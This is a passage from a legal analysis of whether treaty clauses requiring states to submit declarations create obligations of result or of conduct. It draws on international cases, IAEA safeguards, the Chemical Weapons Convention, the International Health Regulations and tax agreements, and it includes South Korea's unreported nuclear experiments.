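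Ireland won on the nature of the duty but lost the case. Article 9(2) limits the duty to information on the state of the sea, on activities "adversely affecting or likely to affect it", and on measures taken under the Convention. The missing passages fell into 14 categories, including the plant's production capacity, expected sales, fuel price and number of employees. Ireland argued that without the reports there would be no plant, and without the plant no discharges into the sea. A different majority, Reisman and Mustill, rejected this argument because the chain of causes was too long. They found that Ireland had not shown that any of the 14 categories was information on the state of the sea or concerned activities likely to harm it. Griffith dissented on this point, so only Mustill was in the majority on both. The headnote in the UN's *Reports of International Arbitral Awards* marks each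 holding as a majority decision but does not name the majorities, so it does not show that the chairman rejected the finding on Article 9(1).

The OSPAR tribunal's reading of "available" in Article 9(2) is the part of the case most relevant to declarations. The tribunal read the word as covering only information that the state had already gathered, so the treaty did not oblige a government to collect or process anything new on request. A treaty can therefore impose a strict duty to disclose information without imposing a duty to gather it. If a treaty required a state to hand over its available production data, and the ministry's files showed 80 tonnes because a clerk at the plant forgot the third area, the ministry would apparently comply by handing over that figure.

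### An assessment that nobody could find

The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The South China Sea Arbitration* (2016) is a stronger example of a strict reporting duty, because China lost. From the end of 2013, China built artificial islands on seven coral reefs, covering about 12.8 million square metres with dredged coral, rock and sand. The Philippines brought a case under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and China refused to take part.

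Article 206 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea applies when a state has reasonable grounds to believe that a planned activity may significantly harm the marine environment. The state must then assess the effects "as far as practicable", and it must communicate reports of the results. Given the size of China's island-building project, the South China Sea tribunal thought China could not reasonably have doubted that the article applied.

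Chinese officials said repeatedly that they had carried out thorough environmental studies, but the tribunal could not find one that met the requirements. It found a statement and a report from China's State Oceanic Administration, both of which fell short of the standards in China's 2002 law on environmental assessments. The tribunal asked China for a copy of any assessment and received nothing. It also cited a 2015 case between Nicaragua and Costa Rica, in which the International Court of Justice refused to accept a government's bare assertion as evidence that it had done a preliminary assessment.

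The tribunal could not say whether China had prepared an assessment, and it decided that it did not need to. Article 206 also required China to communicate the assessment, and the tribunal found a breach because, as far as it knew, China had delivered nothing in writing to any international body.

In Article 206, the qualifier "as far as practicable" applies to the duty to assess but not to the duty to communicate. A state can therefore argue about how thorough an assessment was feasible, but it cannot use the qualifier to justify withholding the results. The absence of a report was visible from outside, so the Philippines did not have to prove what had happened inside Chinese ministries.

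The tribunal said much less about reports that are submitted but inaccurate. Its appointed experts examined public claims by Chinese scientists, such as the claim that damage to the reefs was temporary, and found them largely at odds with the available information. The tribunal used that finding to decide whether China had harmed the reefs. It did not treat the claims as inaccurate reports under Article 206, and did not need to, because it did not accept that they amounted to an assessment.

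That last step suggests that content helps decide whether a state has reported at all, because a document can be so thin that it is not the report the treaty calls for. The same might be true of a declaration that gives a single national total where the treaty asks for a list of plants. This reasoning is harder to apply to a complete and plausible list with one false number. Scanlon and Beckman (2018), in *Assessing Environmental Impact and the Duty to Cooperate*, raise concerns about the tribunal's reasoning on assessments and argue that other approaches could have protected the sea better. The tribunal's finding that a state must send what it has assessed is nonetheless fairly simple and depends little on the disputed science.

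### Two readings of "ensure"

The OSPAR tribunal interpreted "shall ensure" as creating an obligation of result, but eight years later the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) interpreted "ensure" as creating an obligation of conduct. A drafter therefore cannot assume that the word always creates an obligation of result.

The International Seabed Authority runs the international regime for deep-sea mining beyond the limits of national jurisdiction. A private company may explore there only if it has a contract with the Authority and a state as its sponsor. In 2008 two companies sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, both small Pacific states, applied to explore. Nauru feared that an accident could expose it to liabilities far beyond its means, and it pressed for legal advice on a sponsor's obligations. The Authority's Council then put three questions to the tribunal's Seabed Disputes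 Chamber. Anton, Makgill and Payne explain in *Seabed Mining* that the questions concerned the limits of a state's liability for the companies it sponsors. According to Freestone (2011), in *Advisory Opinion of the Seabed Disputes Chamber*, this was the first time anyone had asked the tribunal for an advisory opinion.

The Law of the Sea Convention gives sponsoring states a "responsibility to ensure" that their contractors comply with its rules. In ITLOS's *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area* (2011), the Chamber held that this is an obligation of conduct. A contractor's violation therefore does not by itself put the sponsor in breach. (What diligence required of the sponsors is a matter for later in this report.)

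The Chamber's reasoning applies beyond mining. It observed that treaties often use "ensure" where it would be unreasonable to hold a state liable for every violation by private persons, but equally unreasonable to let the state rely on the rule that it is not responsible for private conduct. A duty of diligence is a compromise between those positions. The International Court of Justice adopted this part of the opinion in 2025, citing the Chamber to support its view that the duty to pursue domestic climate measures is one of conduct.

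Do the two decisions contradict each other? As statements about a single verb, they do. But several differences between the treaties make both results defensible:

- *What follows the verb.* In the OSPAR Convention, states had to ensure something about their own authorities. A government can order its officials to release a document. In the seabed regime, they had to ensure that private companies behaved, often on ships thousands of kilometres away.
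- *The rest of the text.* The OSPAR Convention had a separate phrase, "all possible steps", for duties of effort, so the arbitrators could infer that "ensure" meant something stricter. The Law of the Sea Convention protects a sponsor from liability for damage if it has taken "all necessary and appropriate measures". That exemption fits a duty of diligence much better than a guarantee.
- *The state's other duties.* In the summary of the opinion issued to the press, ITLOS (2011) divided sponsors' obligations into two kinds. One was the duty to ensure that contractors comply. The other consisted of direct obligations, which the sponsor has to meet itself, independently of what its contractor does.

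Under this division, the duty to submit a declaration is a direct obligation, since only the state can submit it. The duty to make companies report honestly resembles the sponsor's duty to ensure. The division helps separate the ministry's performance from the company's, which a clause on accurate declarations tends to combine. It does not determine how strict a direct obligation is, because a treaty can also require a state to use diligence in its own work.

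The judges have not used the vocabulary consistently. In one sentence of the climate opinion, the Court wrote that states must both exercise due diligence and ensure that their plans meet the treaty's requirements. A reader could probably cite that sentence to argue either that "ensure" imposes an obligation of result or that it imposes an obligation of conduct.

### "All measures at its disposal"

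The wording in *LaGrand* is easier to classify. An Arizona court sentenced the German brothers Karl and Walter LaGrand to death for a killing during a 1982 bank robbery. The authorities had not told them, as the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires, that they could ask the German consulate for help. Arizona executed Karl in February 1999. Germany sued the United States on 2 March, the day before Walter's scheduled execution.

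The International Court of Justice ordered the United States to "take all measures at its disposal" to ensure that Arizona did not execute Walter LaGrand before the case was over. Arizona executed him the same day. In June 2001, the Court held that the order had been binding and that the United States had breached it.

The Court found a breach because the United States had failed to take steps that were open to it; the execution alone did not establish the breach. The Court accepted that the order did not require the United States to use powers it did not have, which mattered because the federal government has limited control over a state's criminal justice. It looked at what the authorities had done with the powers they had. The State Department had passed the order to the governor of Arizona without asking for even a temporary stay, and the governor had let the execution go ahead although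 the state's clemency board had recommended a delay.

The order contained the word "ensure", but the phrase before it required the United States only to take measures aimed at Walter LaGrand's survival. The Court later used almost the same words to define obligations of conduct in general. In paragraph 208 of the climate opinion, it said that a state under such an obligation does not act wrongfully if it takes "all measures at its disposal", even if it never reaches the objective. A drafter who puts that phrase before "ensure that the declaration is accurate" has therefore almost certainly written an obligation of conduct.

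*LaGrand* also involved a stricter duty. The treaty required the authorities to tell the brothers without delay about their right to consular help. They did not, and the United States admitted the breach. This duty was like the duty to file a list on time, because the authorities could always perform it.

Lawyers in the OSPAR case drew on *LaGrand* for opposite purposes. Ireland cited it as an example of an obligation of result that an international court could enforce. Reisman relied on another part of the judgment, where the Court let the United States choose how its law would give effect to consular rights in future. Griffith found some support in the case for Ireland's view, but the OSPAR tribunal did not need it. Citing *LaGrand* proves little unless the lawyer also gives the clause in question.

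### A test for reporting clauses

Four features of a treaty decided most of these cases: the verb, its qualifiers, control over the outcome and the treaty's purpose. A fifth, any procedure for corrections, follows from the reasoning in them. The law of treaties calls for reading text, context and purpose together, so these features can't simply be counted, and one clear phrase can outweigh several hints.

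Before applying them, it helps to split the clause into its separate requirements. A typical reporting clause requires a submission by a date, certain contents, and sometimes preparatory work by the ministry. These need separate treatment because a qualifier may apply to one and not another, as in Article 206, where the duty to assess has a qualifier that the duty to communicate lacks.

Courts look at the clause's verb and its object. "Submit", "publish" and "communicate" describe acts that a state can always perform, and courts have treated duties to perform them as obligations of result. "Endeavour", "promote" and "cooperate" suggest an obligation of conduct. "Ensure" is not a reliable guide on its own, because the kind of duty depends on whether the state must ensure an act of its own officials, the behaviour of private companies, or only the existence of a law.

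Qualifiers such as "as far as practicable" or "all measures at its disposal" usually turn the duty they govern into one of conduct. Their position in the sentence determines how much of the duty they affect. Other qualifiers narrow what the duty covers without making it less strict. "Available" and "adversely" did this in the OSPAR case, where the duty was strict but Ireland lost because of the word "adversely". Still others only give the state some discretion. In the climate opinion, the Court found that a duty to "give full consideration" to poorer countries' needs was of this kind and was still binding.

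A court is more likely to find an obligation of result when the state can achieve the result by its own decision, and an obligation of conduct when the result depends on people the state can regulate but not command. The state's control over the outcome was the main difference between the disclosure of a report and the conduct of a mining company.

A treaty's purpose can favour a strict reading of its reporting clause. If the parties rely on each other's figures to decide what they themselves may do, they need accurate figures, not just carefully prepared ones. But an important purpose does not automatically create an obligation of result. The Court regarded climate change as a grave threat, yet it required stringent diligence from states rather than a guarantee that they would achieve their emissions cuts.

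A **correction procedure**, which lets states amend their reports, is the weakest of the five indicators. It can support reading the duty as one of conduct or as one of result, and none of these courts had to decide what follows from it.

The table applies the test to five invented clauses, again with a state that declares 80 tonnes when its industry made 125.

| Clause | Probable duty | Is the wrong figure enough for a breach? |
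|---|---|---|
| "Shall submit an accurate declaration of its production by 31 March" | Result, for both the date and the figure | Yes, subject to any margin in the treaty |
| "Shall submit a declaration of its production by 31 March" | Result for the date; the figure is open to argument | Probably, but no court discussed here has said so |
| "Shall take all measures at its disposal to ensure that its declaration is accurate" | Conduct | No, the claimant must also show a step that the ministry failed to take |
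| "Shall ensure that producers are required to file accurate returns" | Result on Reisman's approach, but the result is a law | No on that approach, if the law exists and is adequate |
| "Shall make available information on its production that it holds" | Result, limited to the state's own files | No, if the files also say 80 |

The fourth row is less certain than the table suggests. The OSPAR majority read similar words as a promise that disclosure would happen, so a claimant could argue that producers must in fact file accurate returns. But the majority relied on the authorities being organs of the state, which producers are not. The seabed opinion is the closer precedent for private companies, and it would add at most a duty on the state to exercise diligence in seeing that they obey the law.

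### Where the indicators conflict

"Each party shall ensure that its declaration is accurate" is the hardest clause to classify, and a drafter might easily write it. It is close to the OSPAR case because the declaration is the state's own document, but also to the seabed opinion because the declaration's accuracy depends on what companies have in their storerooms and what they tell the ministry. The indicator of control supports classifying the duty either way, since the state controls what it signs but not all the facts behind it.

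If a treaty requires a state to "ensure" that its declaration is accurate, the clause seems slightly better read as an obligation of result. In its seabed opinion, the Chamber read "ensure" as a duty of diligence because it reasoned that a state should not answer for every violation by a private person. A claimant under this clause complains that the state itself told the other parties something untrue after promising accuracy, and does not ask it to answer for the company's false return. The ministry could have stated any doubts in the declaration, and the parties could easily have found words that promised only careful work. A judge may still hesitate if the treaty gives governments little time to check their figures, or if a company's deception would have defeated any check. The judge could then rely on the seabed opinion to read "ensure" as requiring diligence, without straining the word.

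The conflict is different in a clause without "accurate" or "ensure", such as the one in the second row of the table, which has a strict verb, "submit", but no standard for the contents. A court could follow the climate opinion's treatment of national plans and require diligence in preparing the figure. It could also read a declaration "of its production" as a declaration of the production that took place, so that declaring 80 tonnes would not satisfy the clause. The second reading is stronger for a simple quantity, for the reason already given about inventories and plans, but it weakens as the figure depends more on estimates.

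Even a clear qualifier can leave another part of the clause ambiguous. Suppose a state "shall, as far as practicable, collect data from producers, and shall submit the national total". Collection is an obligation of conduct and submission is one of result, as in Article 206. But the "national total" could mean the true total or the total of the data that the ministry could practicably collect. On the first reading, the qualifier gives the state almost no protection, because incomplete data would put it in breach of the duty to submit even if it had collected all it practicably could. That suggests the second reading. The treaty's purpose may suggest the first if the other parties need to know how much of the chemical exists.

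A treaty's purpose should not always override its wording. A broad right to information would have served the OSPAR Convention's purpose of protecting the sea, but the tribunal still gave effect to the restrictive words in Article 9(2). A claimant who can point only to the importance of verification has a weak argument against an express qualifier, though a stronger one where the text is silent.

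The dispute is most evenly balanced when the treaty has a correction procedure. A government can revive the argument from Ago's article 21 that a wrong figure is no breach until the state fails to correct it. A claimant will answer that a duty to correct an error makes sense only if the original was not what the treaty required. The government's argument is good if the treaty treats an amended declaration as the original, filed on the original date. If the treaty merely requires a state to send a correction within 30 days of discovering a mistake, the procedure provides a quick remedy but leaves open whether the mistake was a breach. The claimant then has the better case wherever the rest of the clause requires a correct figure.

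## What existing treaties require a declaration to get right

A court that classes a reporting duty as an obligation of result must still identify the result. For a declaration of quantities, the state may be required only to file on time, to report the underlying records faithfully, or to give a figure that matches the facts. Effort is no defence under any of these readings, but a wrong figure taken accurately from the records can meet the second requirement while failing the third.

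### Filed, faithful or true

If the required result is submission, the state complies when the treaty body receives the right kind of document by the deadline. The main advantage of this reading is that a date stamp can prove compliance, without anyone inspecting a storeroom. It also fits a clause with no word such as "accurate", and it lets a government correct a figure without admitting a breach. But a ministry could also meet the reporting duty by declaring 80 tonnes when its own files showed 125. A deliberate lie of that kind would breach the duty to perform treaties in good faith, but a typing mistake would not.

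If the required result is a faithful report, the declaration must match the records from which the ministry compiled it. A ministry can always achieve this, since it only has to copy and add correctly, and an inspector can check it by comparing the declaration with the records. But a faithful copy of an inaccurate record is still wrong, and a state could even benefit from poor bookkeeping unless the treaty also regulates the books. It can also be unclear which records count. If the plant's log shows 125 tonnes and the company return shows 80, a declaration of 80 matches the return but not the log.

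The case for requiring a declaration to match the facts is that other governments want to know how much of a chemical exists, and a ledger is useful to them only as evidence of that. The declaring state can also investigate its own industry far more easily than they can, so it makes sense for that state to bear the risk of error. The case against is that no scale is exact. Without a margin, every country with a large industry would be in breach every year, and governments would stop taking such breaches seriously. A ministry that regards each correction as an admission of breach may also keep quiet about its mistakes. That last objection seems to justify a safe way to file corrections more than a lower standard for the figure.

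The table assumes that the ministry files on time and that the true figure is 125 tonnes.

| Error | Breach if the state owes a submission? | A faithful report? | The facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry types 80 although its file shows 125 | No | Yes | Yes |
| The company return omits one area that the plant's log includes | No | Only if the log counts as the record | Yes |
| A faulty scale at the plant produces a log entry of 118 | No | No | Yes, if 118 is outside the margin |
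| The ministry has never heard of the company | No | No, unless the treaty requires records of every producer | Yes |
| The company keeps a tank off its own books | No | No | Yes |

### Reports that rest on required records

Nuclear safeguards agreements come closest to requiring a faithful report. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect all their nuclear material in peaceful use. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153, is the template for these agreements.

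Under the template, the state must arrange for records to be kept in each "material balance area", a zone in which staff can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays (paragraph 51). The measurements used for the records must meet the latest international standards or be equivalent in quality (paragraph 55). The state's reports must be based on those records (paragraph 61). The regular accounting reports must use the "data available as of the date of reporting" and "may be corrected" afterwards (paragraph 63).

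Suppose a plant ships a drum on 28 March and records that it holds 10.0 kilograms of uranium. The state has to report the shipment within 30 days of the end of the month, and it reports that figure on 30 April. In May a laboratory finds that the drum held 9.8 kilograms. Although the reported figure was wrong, the state met its duty because the figure matched the data available in April. The state now files a correction.

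The template defines a correction as an entry "to rectify an identified mistake or to reflect an improved measurement". The laboratory result is an improved measurement. If a clerk had typed 1.0 instead of 10.0, the same procedure would rectify a mistake, but the original report would not have matched the record. A reader therefore cannot tell from a correction alone whether the first report breached the agreement.

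The template even gives unexplained differences their own line in the report. If an area starts with 100 kilograms, receives 20 and ships 15, its book inventory is 105. If staff then measure 104.6 kilograms, the calculation is:

material unaccounted for = book inventory − physical inventory = 105 − 104.6 = 0.4 kilograms

The state has to report the 0.4 gap. The physical inventory is a sum of "measured or derived estimates", and the IAEA must state the limits of accuracy in its own conclusion for each area. A plant manager who adjusts the count to remove the gap puts the state in a worse legal position than one who reports it.

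A state cannot excuse an inaccurate report by pointing to poor records, because the duties to measure and record are separate from the duty to report. A state that uses a faulty scale may breach paragraph 55 even if its report copies the readings perfectly. Leaving a batch out of the accounting records breaches paragraph 56, which requires them to show all inventory changes. Together, these duties come close to requiring that reports be true, with an allowance for facts that good measurement could not show at the time.

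The wording is stricter for a state's first report. Paragraph 62 calls for a report on "all nuclear material" under safeguards that reflects the situation on a given day. Only the next paragraph, which covers later reports, allows for "data available". A claimant could therefore argue that the first inventory has to match the facts. The state would answer that paragraph 61 requires every report to be based on records. The wording favors the claimant, although it would be odd to expect a country's first inventory to be more exact than its later ones.

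Individual agreements can also be stricter than the template. South Korea's agreement, reproduced in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 31 October 1975* (1976), keeps the sentence about available data and later correction, but it requires reports to show "all changes" in the inventory, where the template says only "changes". Adding "all" makes it harder to defend a report that omits a change entirely.

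Inspectors may verify that reports are consistent with records, and may separately verify the location, identity, quantity and composition of the material. A mismatch between the report and the records means the reporting went wrong, while a mismatch between the records and the material could come from measurement error, loss, theft or a false entry.

### Stricter duties for what the state controls or knows

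The Additional Protocol, a 1997 model text known as INFCIRC/540, widens what states report to give the IAEA a better chance of finding undeclared activities. Under Article 2.a, the state "shall provide the Agency with a declaration containing" listed items, while under Article 2.b it "shall make every reasonable effort" to provide others (reprinted in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, 2026).

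Both Article 2.a and Article 2.b cover research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material. The strict duty in Article 2.a applies if the government funds, authorises or controls the research, or has someone carry it out on its behalf, a category the Congressional Research Service (2017) summarises as "government-controlled". If a private company does the work independently, Article 2.b applies, and only to research on enrichment, reprocessing or certain kinds of waste. A ministry that overlooks a laboratory it pays for has therefore failed to provide required information. If it overlooks a private laboratory, the IAEA also has to ask whether the search was reasonable. Courts use the same logic of control to classify reporting clauses.

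Article 2.a requires the state to supply the information, but how precise it must be depends on the item. For uranium mines, the state gives an *estimated* annual capacity but the *current* annual production. For some material exempt from safeguards, the quantities "may be in the form of estimates". The neighbouring item, on material exempt because there is so little of it, does not include this permission, which suggests that estimates are not acceptable there. Several items also include a note that they do not require detailed nuclear material accountancy.

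Under the Protocol, a state must update most of its information by 15 May each year and tell the IAEA if nothing has changed. It must also clarify its information on request. Under Article 4.d, the IAEA may not draw a conclusion about a question or inconsistency until the state has had a chance to clear it up. This protects a state with an innocent explanation, but it governs how the IAEA reaches conclusions and does not make the original declaration correct.

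The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a similar division according to what a state can be expected to know. Article III covers the weapons themselves, while industrial production figures, like the 125 tonnes in the example, come under another part of the treaty. The OPCW's *Article III* gives each state 30 days from the treaty's entry into force for it to specify the "precise location, aggregate quantity and detailed inventory" of chemical weapons that it owns or possesses, or that are anywhere under its jurisdiction or control. The annex allows little approximation. The OPCW's *A. Declarations* requires the total quantity of each chemical, the geographical coordinates of each storage facility and a detailed site diagram.

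Article III is the clearest example among the five texts of a duty to state the facts. "Precise" and "detailed" describe the contents of the declaration, and the wording does not limit them to what the records show. A government that miscounts its shells has probably breached Article III, even if the army's ledger contained the same mistake.

The same article sets a lower standard for old chemical weapons and for weapons that one state abandoned on another's territory. The state must declare whether it has any and "provide all available information". Many of these weapons are shells left in the ground after the world wars, often with no inventory. A government that knows of a burial site but not how many shells are there can comply by reporting what it knows.

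"Declare whether" carries no such limit, so a state that answers "no" and later digs up a shell might seem to be in breach. The drafters dealt with part of this problem by letting a state choose not to apply the article to chemical weapons that it buried on its territory before 1977 and that remain buried, or that it dumped at sea before 1985.

Article III requires updates only for riot control agents, such as tear gas, and the state must make them within 30 days after any change takes effect. It has no general procedure for correcting a weapons inventory, although another party can seek clarification under Article IX. A state would struggle to argue from this text that a wrong inventory becomes a breach only if nobody corrects it.

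### Information "available to it"

Article 6 of the International Health Regulations concerns facts that change by the hour. A state has 24 hours to notify the World Health Organization (WHO) of any event that may be a public health emergency of international concern. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision authorising Member States* (2024) reproduces the amended rule, which counts the 24 hours from the state's assessment of the information, not from the first case. According to WHO's *International Health Regulations*, the amended text has been current since 19 September 2025 and applies to 182 of the 196 parties.

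After the first notification, Article 6(2) requires the state to keep sending "timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed public health information available to it". The words "available to it" mean that accuracy is judged against the information the state has. If laboratories have confirmed 40 cases and the ministry reports 40 confirmed cases, the report is accurate even if 300 people turn out to have been infected. But if the ministry's files already show 300 infections and it reports 40, the state has breached the duty.

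The state therefore owes a faithful report of what it knows. Unlike the safeguards rule, Article 6 specifies no set of records, so the parties can disagree about whose knowledge counts as the state's. The text can be read to mean that a case count in a provincial hospital's computer becomes available to the state when a doctor enters it, or only when the capital receives it. The earlier moment is easier to defend for a public hospital that already has to report such cases to the ministry.

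A government also cannot avoid a breach by learning as little as possible, because Article 5 requires each party to develop the capacity to detect, assess and report events. A ministry without a working surveillance system may report everything available to it under Article 6 and still breach Article 5. The safeguards template likewise covers poor bookkeeping with a separate duty to produce the information.

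The 2024 amendments also changed "may" to "should" in Article 8, so a state that lacks enough information to complete the assessment should now keep WHO advised. "Should" is weaker than "shall", but it gives an uncertain government some reason to report early and revise the figures later.

### When the treaty expects errors

The US Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act requires foreign banks to report accounts that Americans hold. Under a Model 1 agreement, the banks report to their own government, which passes the data to the United States. The chain resembles the one for chemicals, with bank reports in place of company returns.

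Under these agreements, some omissions do not count as errors. Under the U.S. Treasury's *Model 1A IGA Reciprocal, Preexisting TIEA or DTC* (2014), an account is not a "U.S. Reportable Account" if the bank has applied the prescribed due diligence procedures without identifying it as one. A list can therefore be complete even if it omits an American's account that shows none of the signs the bank must check for. The treaty requires a report of the result of a prescribed method, as with an emissions inventory that multiplies fuel by an agreed factor.

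The protection covers only the partner country's reports. The reciprocal version also requires the United States to send data about accounts that residents of the partner country hold at American banks. The definition of these accounts includes an individual's deposit account that earns more than $10 of interest in a year, and it has no exclusion for accounts that the bank failed to identify. The same oversight could therefore count as an omission at an American bank but not at a French one.

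Article 5 deals with the errors that remain. The version in Law Insider's *Minor and Administrative Errors* applies when the US authority has "reason to believe" that administrative or other minor errors may have led to "incorrect or incomplete information reporting" or to "other infringements of this Agreement". The US authority then notifies the partner's authority, which must use its domestic law, including any penalties, to obtain corrected or complete information. A signed agreement that Tax Management India reproduces lets either government notify the other. A separate paragraph covers "significant non-compliance", which the notifying authority must have *determined* to exist.

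Under the first paragraph, minor errors can lead to incorrect reporting or to *other* infringements, so incorrect reporting is presumably an infringement too. On that reading, the procedure treats an innocent mistake as a small breach rather than as compliance, and the remedy is only to get the right figure.

The word "infringement" does not identify the infringer. The parties to the agreement are governments, but the paragraph directs the partner's authority to act against the source of the bad data, which will usually be a bank. The heavier sanction also falls on banks, because Article 5 allows the United States to treat a bank as "nonparticipating". A government could argue that it meets its own duty by passing on what the banks send and pursuing them when something is wrong. The phrase "infringements of this Agreement" weakens that argument but does not rule it out.

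### The five texts compared

| Instrument | Operative words | Result the state owes | Effect of an honest error | Correction route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards agreements (INFCIRC/153) | Reports "based on data available as of the date of reporting" | A faithful report of records that meet set standards | No breach of the reporting duty if the report matched the records and current data; poor records may be a separate breach | Later correction "as required" |
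| Additional Protocol (INFCIRC/540), Article 2 | "Shall provide" (2.a); "every reasonable effort" (2.b) | The facts, at the detail each item sets (2.a); none, because the duty is one of conduct (2.b) | Probably a breach of 2.a, unless the item allows estimates; no breach of 2.b if the effort was reasonable | Yearly updates, clarification on request, and a chance to explain |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article III | "Precise location, aggregate quantity and detailed inventory"; "all available information" | The facts for current stocks; a faithful report of available details for old and abandoned weapons | Probably a breach for current stocks; no breach over details of old weapons that the state did not have | 30-day updates for riot control agents only; clarification under Article IX |
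| International Health Regulations, Article 6 | "Accurate" information "available to it" | A faithful report of what the state knows | No breach if the state passed on what it had | Continuing reports to WHO |
| US Model 1 tax agreement, Article 5 | "Incorrect or incomplete information reporting" | Correct data on the accounts that count as reportable | Apparently a minor infringement; no error if proper checks missed an American's account | Notice, then domestic law to obtain corrected data |

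Filing a declaration is not enough by itself under any of the five. The entries on honest error are based on readings of the wording, not on rulings, and the "probably" for Article III is based on the adjectives "precise" and "detailed". An honest error is easiest to excuse where the text ties accuracy to a source, such as available data or a prescribed check, and hardest where the text only names a quantity that the state has to specify.

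### South Korea's unreported experiments

South Korea had been under IAEA safeguards since 1975, but by 2004 its reports had left out nuclear material for more than twenty years. Its Additional Protocol entered into force in February 2004. That August, as it submitted its first declaration under the Protocol, it told the IAEA that scientists at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had used lasers to enrich uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) sets out what inspectors then established and what South Korea told them.

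| Activity | Material | What the reports left out or got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical enrichment, 1979–1981 | 700 grams of natural uranium oxide, barely enriched | Use of the uranium in the experiment |
| Plutonium separation, 1982 | 2.5 kilograms of depleted uranium, containing about 0.7 grams of plutonium after irradiation | The resulting solution and waste; false entries about the fuel |
| Production of uranium metal, 1980s | About 154 kilograms of natural uranium metal | Production, storage, use and losses |
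| Laser enrichment, 2000 | 3.5 kilograms of natural uranium; 200 milligrams enriched to 10.2% on average and 77% at most | The uranium used and the enriched product |

The quantities were tiny by weapons standards. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and the irradiated fuel contained less than a ten-thousandth of that.

Two of the reports South Korea did file were false. A list dated 31 May 1982 placed a small fuel assembly in a research reactor, although scientists had dissolved it that April and May. In September 1983 the government reported that the same assembly had been discarded and had never been irradiated. The reactor's accounting records did not show the solution the scientists had made from it, so a report could have matched those records on that point and still have hidden the plutonium.

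South Korean authorities told the IAEA that scientists had carried out the experiments "without the knowledge or authorization of the Government". They said only the president of the scientists' institute had authorised the laser work, which involved about 14 scientists. The Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures* adds that the scientists' institute did not tell the science ministry about the laser enrichment until late June 2004. In its view, the ministry breached the safeguards agreement "as a result of its ignorance", which treats ignorance as the cause of the breach and not as a defence.

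The South Korean government had earlier refused IAEA requests to visit the laser centre, in December 2002 and April 2003. It let inspectors in in March 2004 but did not allow them to take environmental samples, and it still said that the laser enrichment programme used no nuclear material. Officials may have believed this if the institute was still hiding the work. On plutonium, the IAEA had found suspicious particles in 1997 and raised the matter in 1999, but South Korea did not acknowledge the experiment until March 2004.

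The Director General listed four groups of "failures" by South Korea to report "in accordance with its obligations", covering nuclear material, waste and the design of facilities. South Korea had by then filed corrective inventory reports. On 26 November 2004 the Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees safeguards, agreed on a conclusion (IAEA, 2004). The Board shared the Director General's view that the failure to report was "of serious concern", but its conclusion did not use the words "breach" or "non-compliance". The Board noted that the quantities were not significant and that nothing indicated that the experiments had continued. It welcomed the corrections and South Korea's cooperation, and asked for further reports "as appropriate".

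### What the Board's response says about breach

The episode is strong evidence against the view that a state owes only a submission. South Korea had filed reports, and the IAEA still found that it had failed to report. Nor did the Director General's findings turn on how carefully the ministry had supervised the institute. He recorded the claim that the government did not know, and he listed the omissions as failures of the state all the same. (Whether the institute's acts counted as the state's own is a matter of attribution.)

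It is harder to tell whether South Korea had to report the true facts or only to report faithfully what properly kept records showed. Its agreement required accounting records of all inventory changes, so the missing entries were failures under either reading. The two readings would lead to different results if complete, well-kept records had been wrong because of, for example, an undetectable fault in an instrument, but that did not happen here.

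The IAEA Board welcomed the corrective reports but, in the same document, still called the original failure to report serious. This fits James Crawford's view that later conduct cannot undo a breach, and it weighs against using the phrase "may be corrected" as a general defence. But the experiments had gone unreported for years, so a state that corrects a misread scale a month later could reasonably argue that the case has little bearing on its own.

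The Board's silence about "non-compliance" is weak evidence that there was no breach. Under the IAEA's Statute, a finding of non-compliance leads to a report to the UN Security Council, so member states have reasons to avoid the word that are unrelated to the meaning of a reporting clause. Similarly, the IMF was reluctant to sanction members for breaching their duty to supply economic data because the sanctions were relatively severe. The Board also explained its mild response by citing small quantities and good cooperation, which bear on how serious the failure was, not on whether it occurred.

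Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) compares South Korea's case with Iran's. The IAEA issued reports on both in the same week of November 2004. The article argues that South Korea had admitted to every kind of violation that the IAEA had found in Iran up to 2003, and had enriched uranium to a higher level, yet did not receive "even a slap on the wrist". The Board formally found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005. If the comparison is fair, similar omissions received different labels, which is a further reason not to infer much from the label.

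South Korea's agreement provides for binding arbitration of most disputes about its interpretation, and a tribunal would have had to rule on whether the omissions were breaches. The Board, which is not a court, only had to decide what to do next. Its practice can still help a later tribunal interpret the agreement, because the IAEA is one of the two parties to it. South Korea, the other party, filed the missing reports, which suggests it accepted that it owed them. This is useful evidence of how the agreement treats a failure to report concealed material, but whether an honest miscount is a breach still depends on each treaty's wording.

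## Judging diligent effort when the duty is one of conduct

When a treaty requires only effort, as Article 2.b of the Additional Protocol does, a court reviewing a wrong figure has to assess how hard the state tried to get it right. The court considers what the state knew or should have known, what it could have done, what rules it made and how seriously its officials enforced them. It expects more where the risk is greater. The leading cases concern a massacre, a river and deep-sea mining, so their method applies only by analogy to a ministry that compiles company returns.

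### Knowledge and means

In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces killed thousands of Muslim men and boys from Srebrenica. Bosnia had already sued Serbia at the International Court of Justice (ICJ). Serbia's government had close political, military and financial ties to the Bosnian Serb forces. The ICJ (2007) classed the duty to prevent genocide as an obligation of conduct (para. 430). It held that Serbia had breached this duty, even though it did not find that the authorities in Belgrade knew for certain that genocide was coming.

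The Court held that a state must act once it learns of a serious risk, or "should normally have learned" of it. On 14 July 1995 the European Union's negotiator, Carl Bildt, told President Slobodan Milošević that he was seriously concerned and pressed him to let aid organisations reach the people of Srebrenica. The Court concluded that the government could hardly have been unaware of the danger.

By the same test, a ministry can be responsible for an error it never noticed. If the OPCW writes to a ministry that a trading partner's imports exceed the declared exports by 45 tonnes, and nobody opens the letter, a court would probably still treat the ministry as warned.

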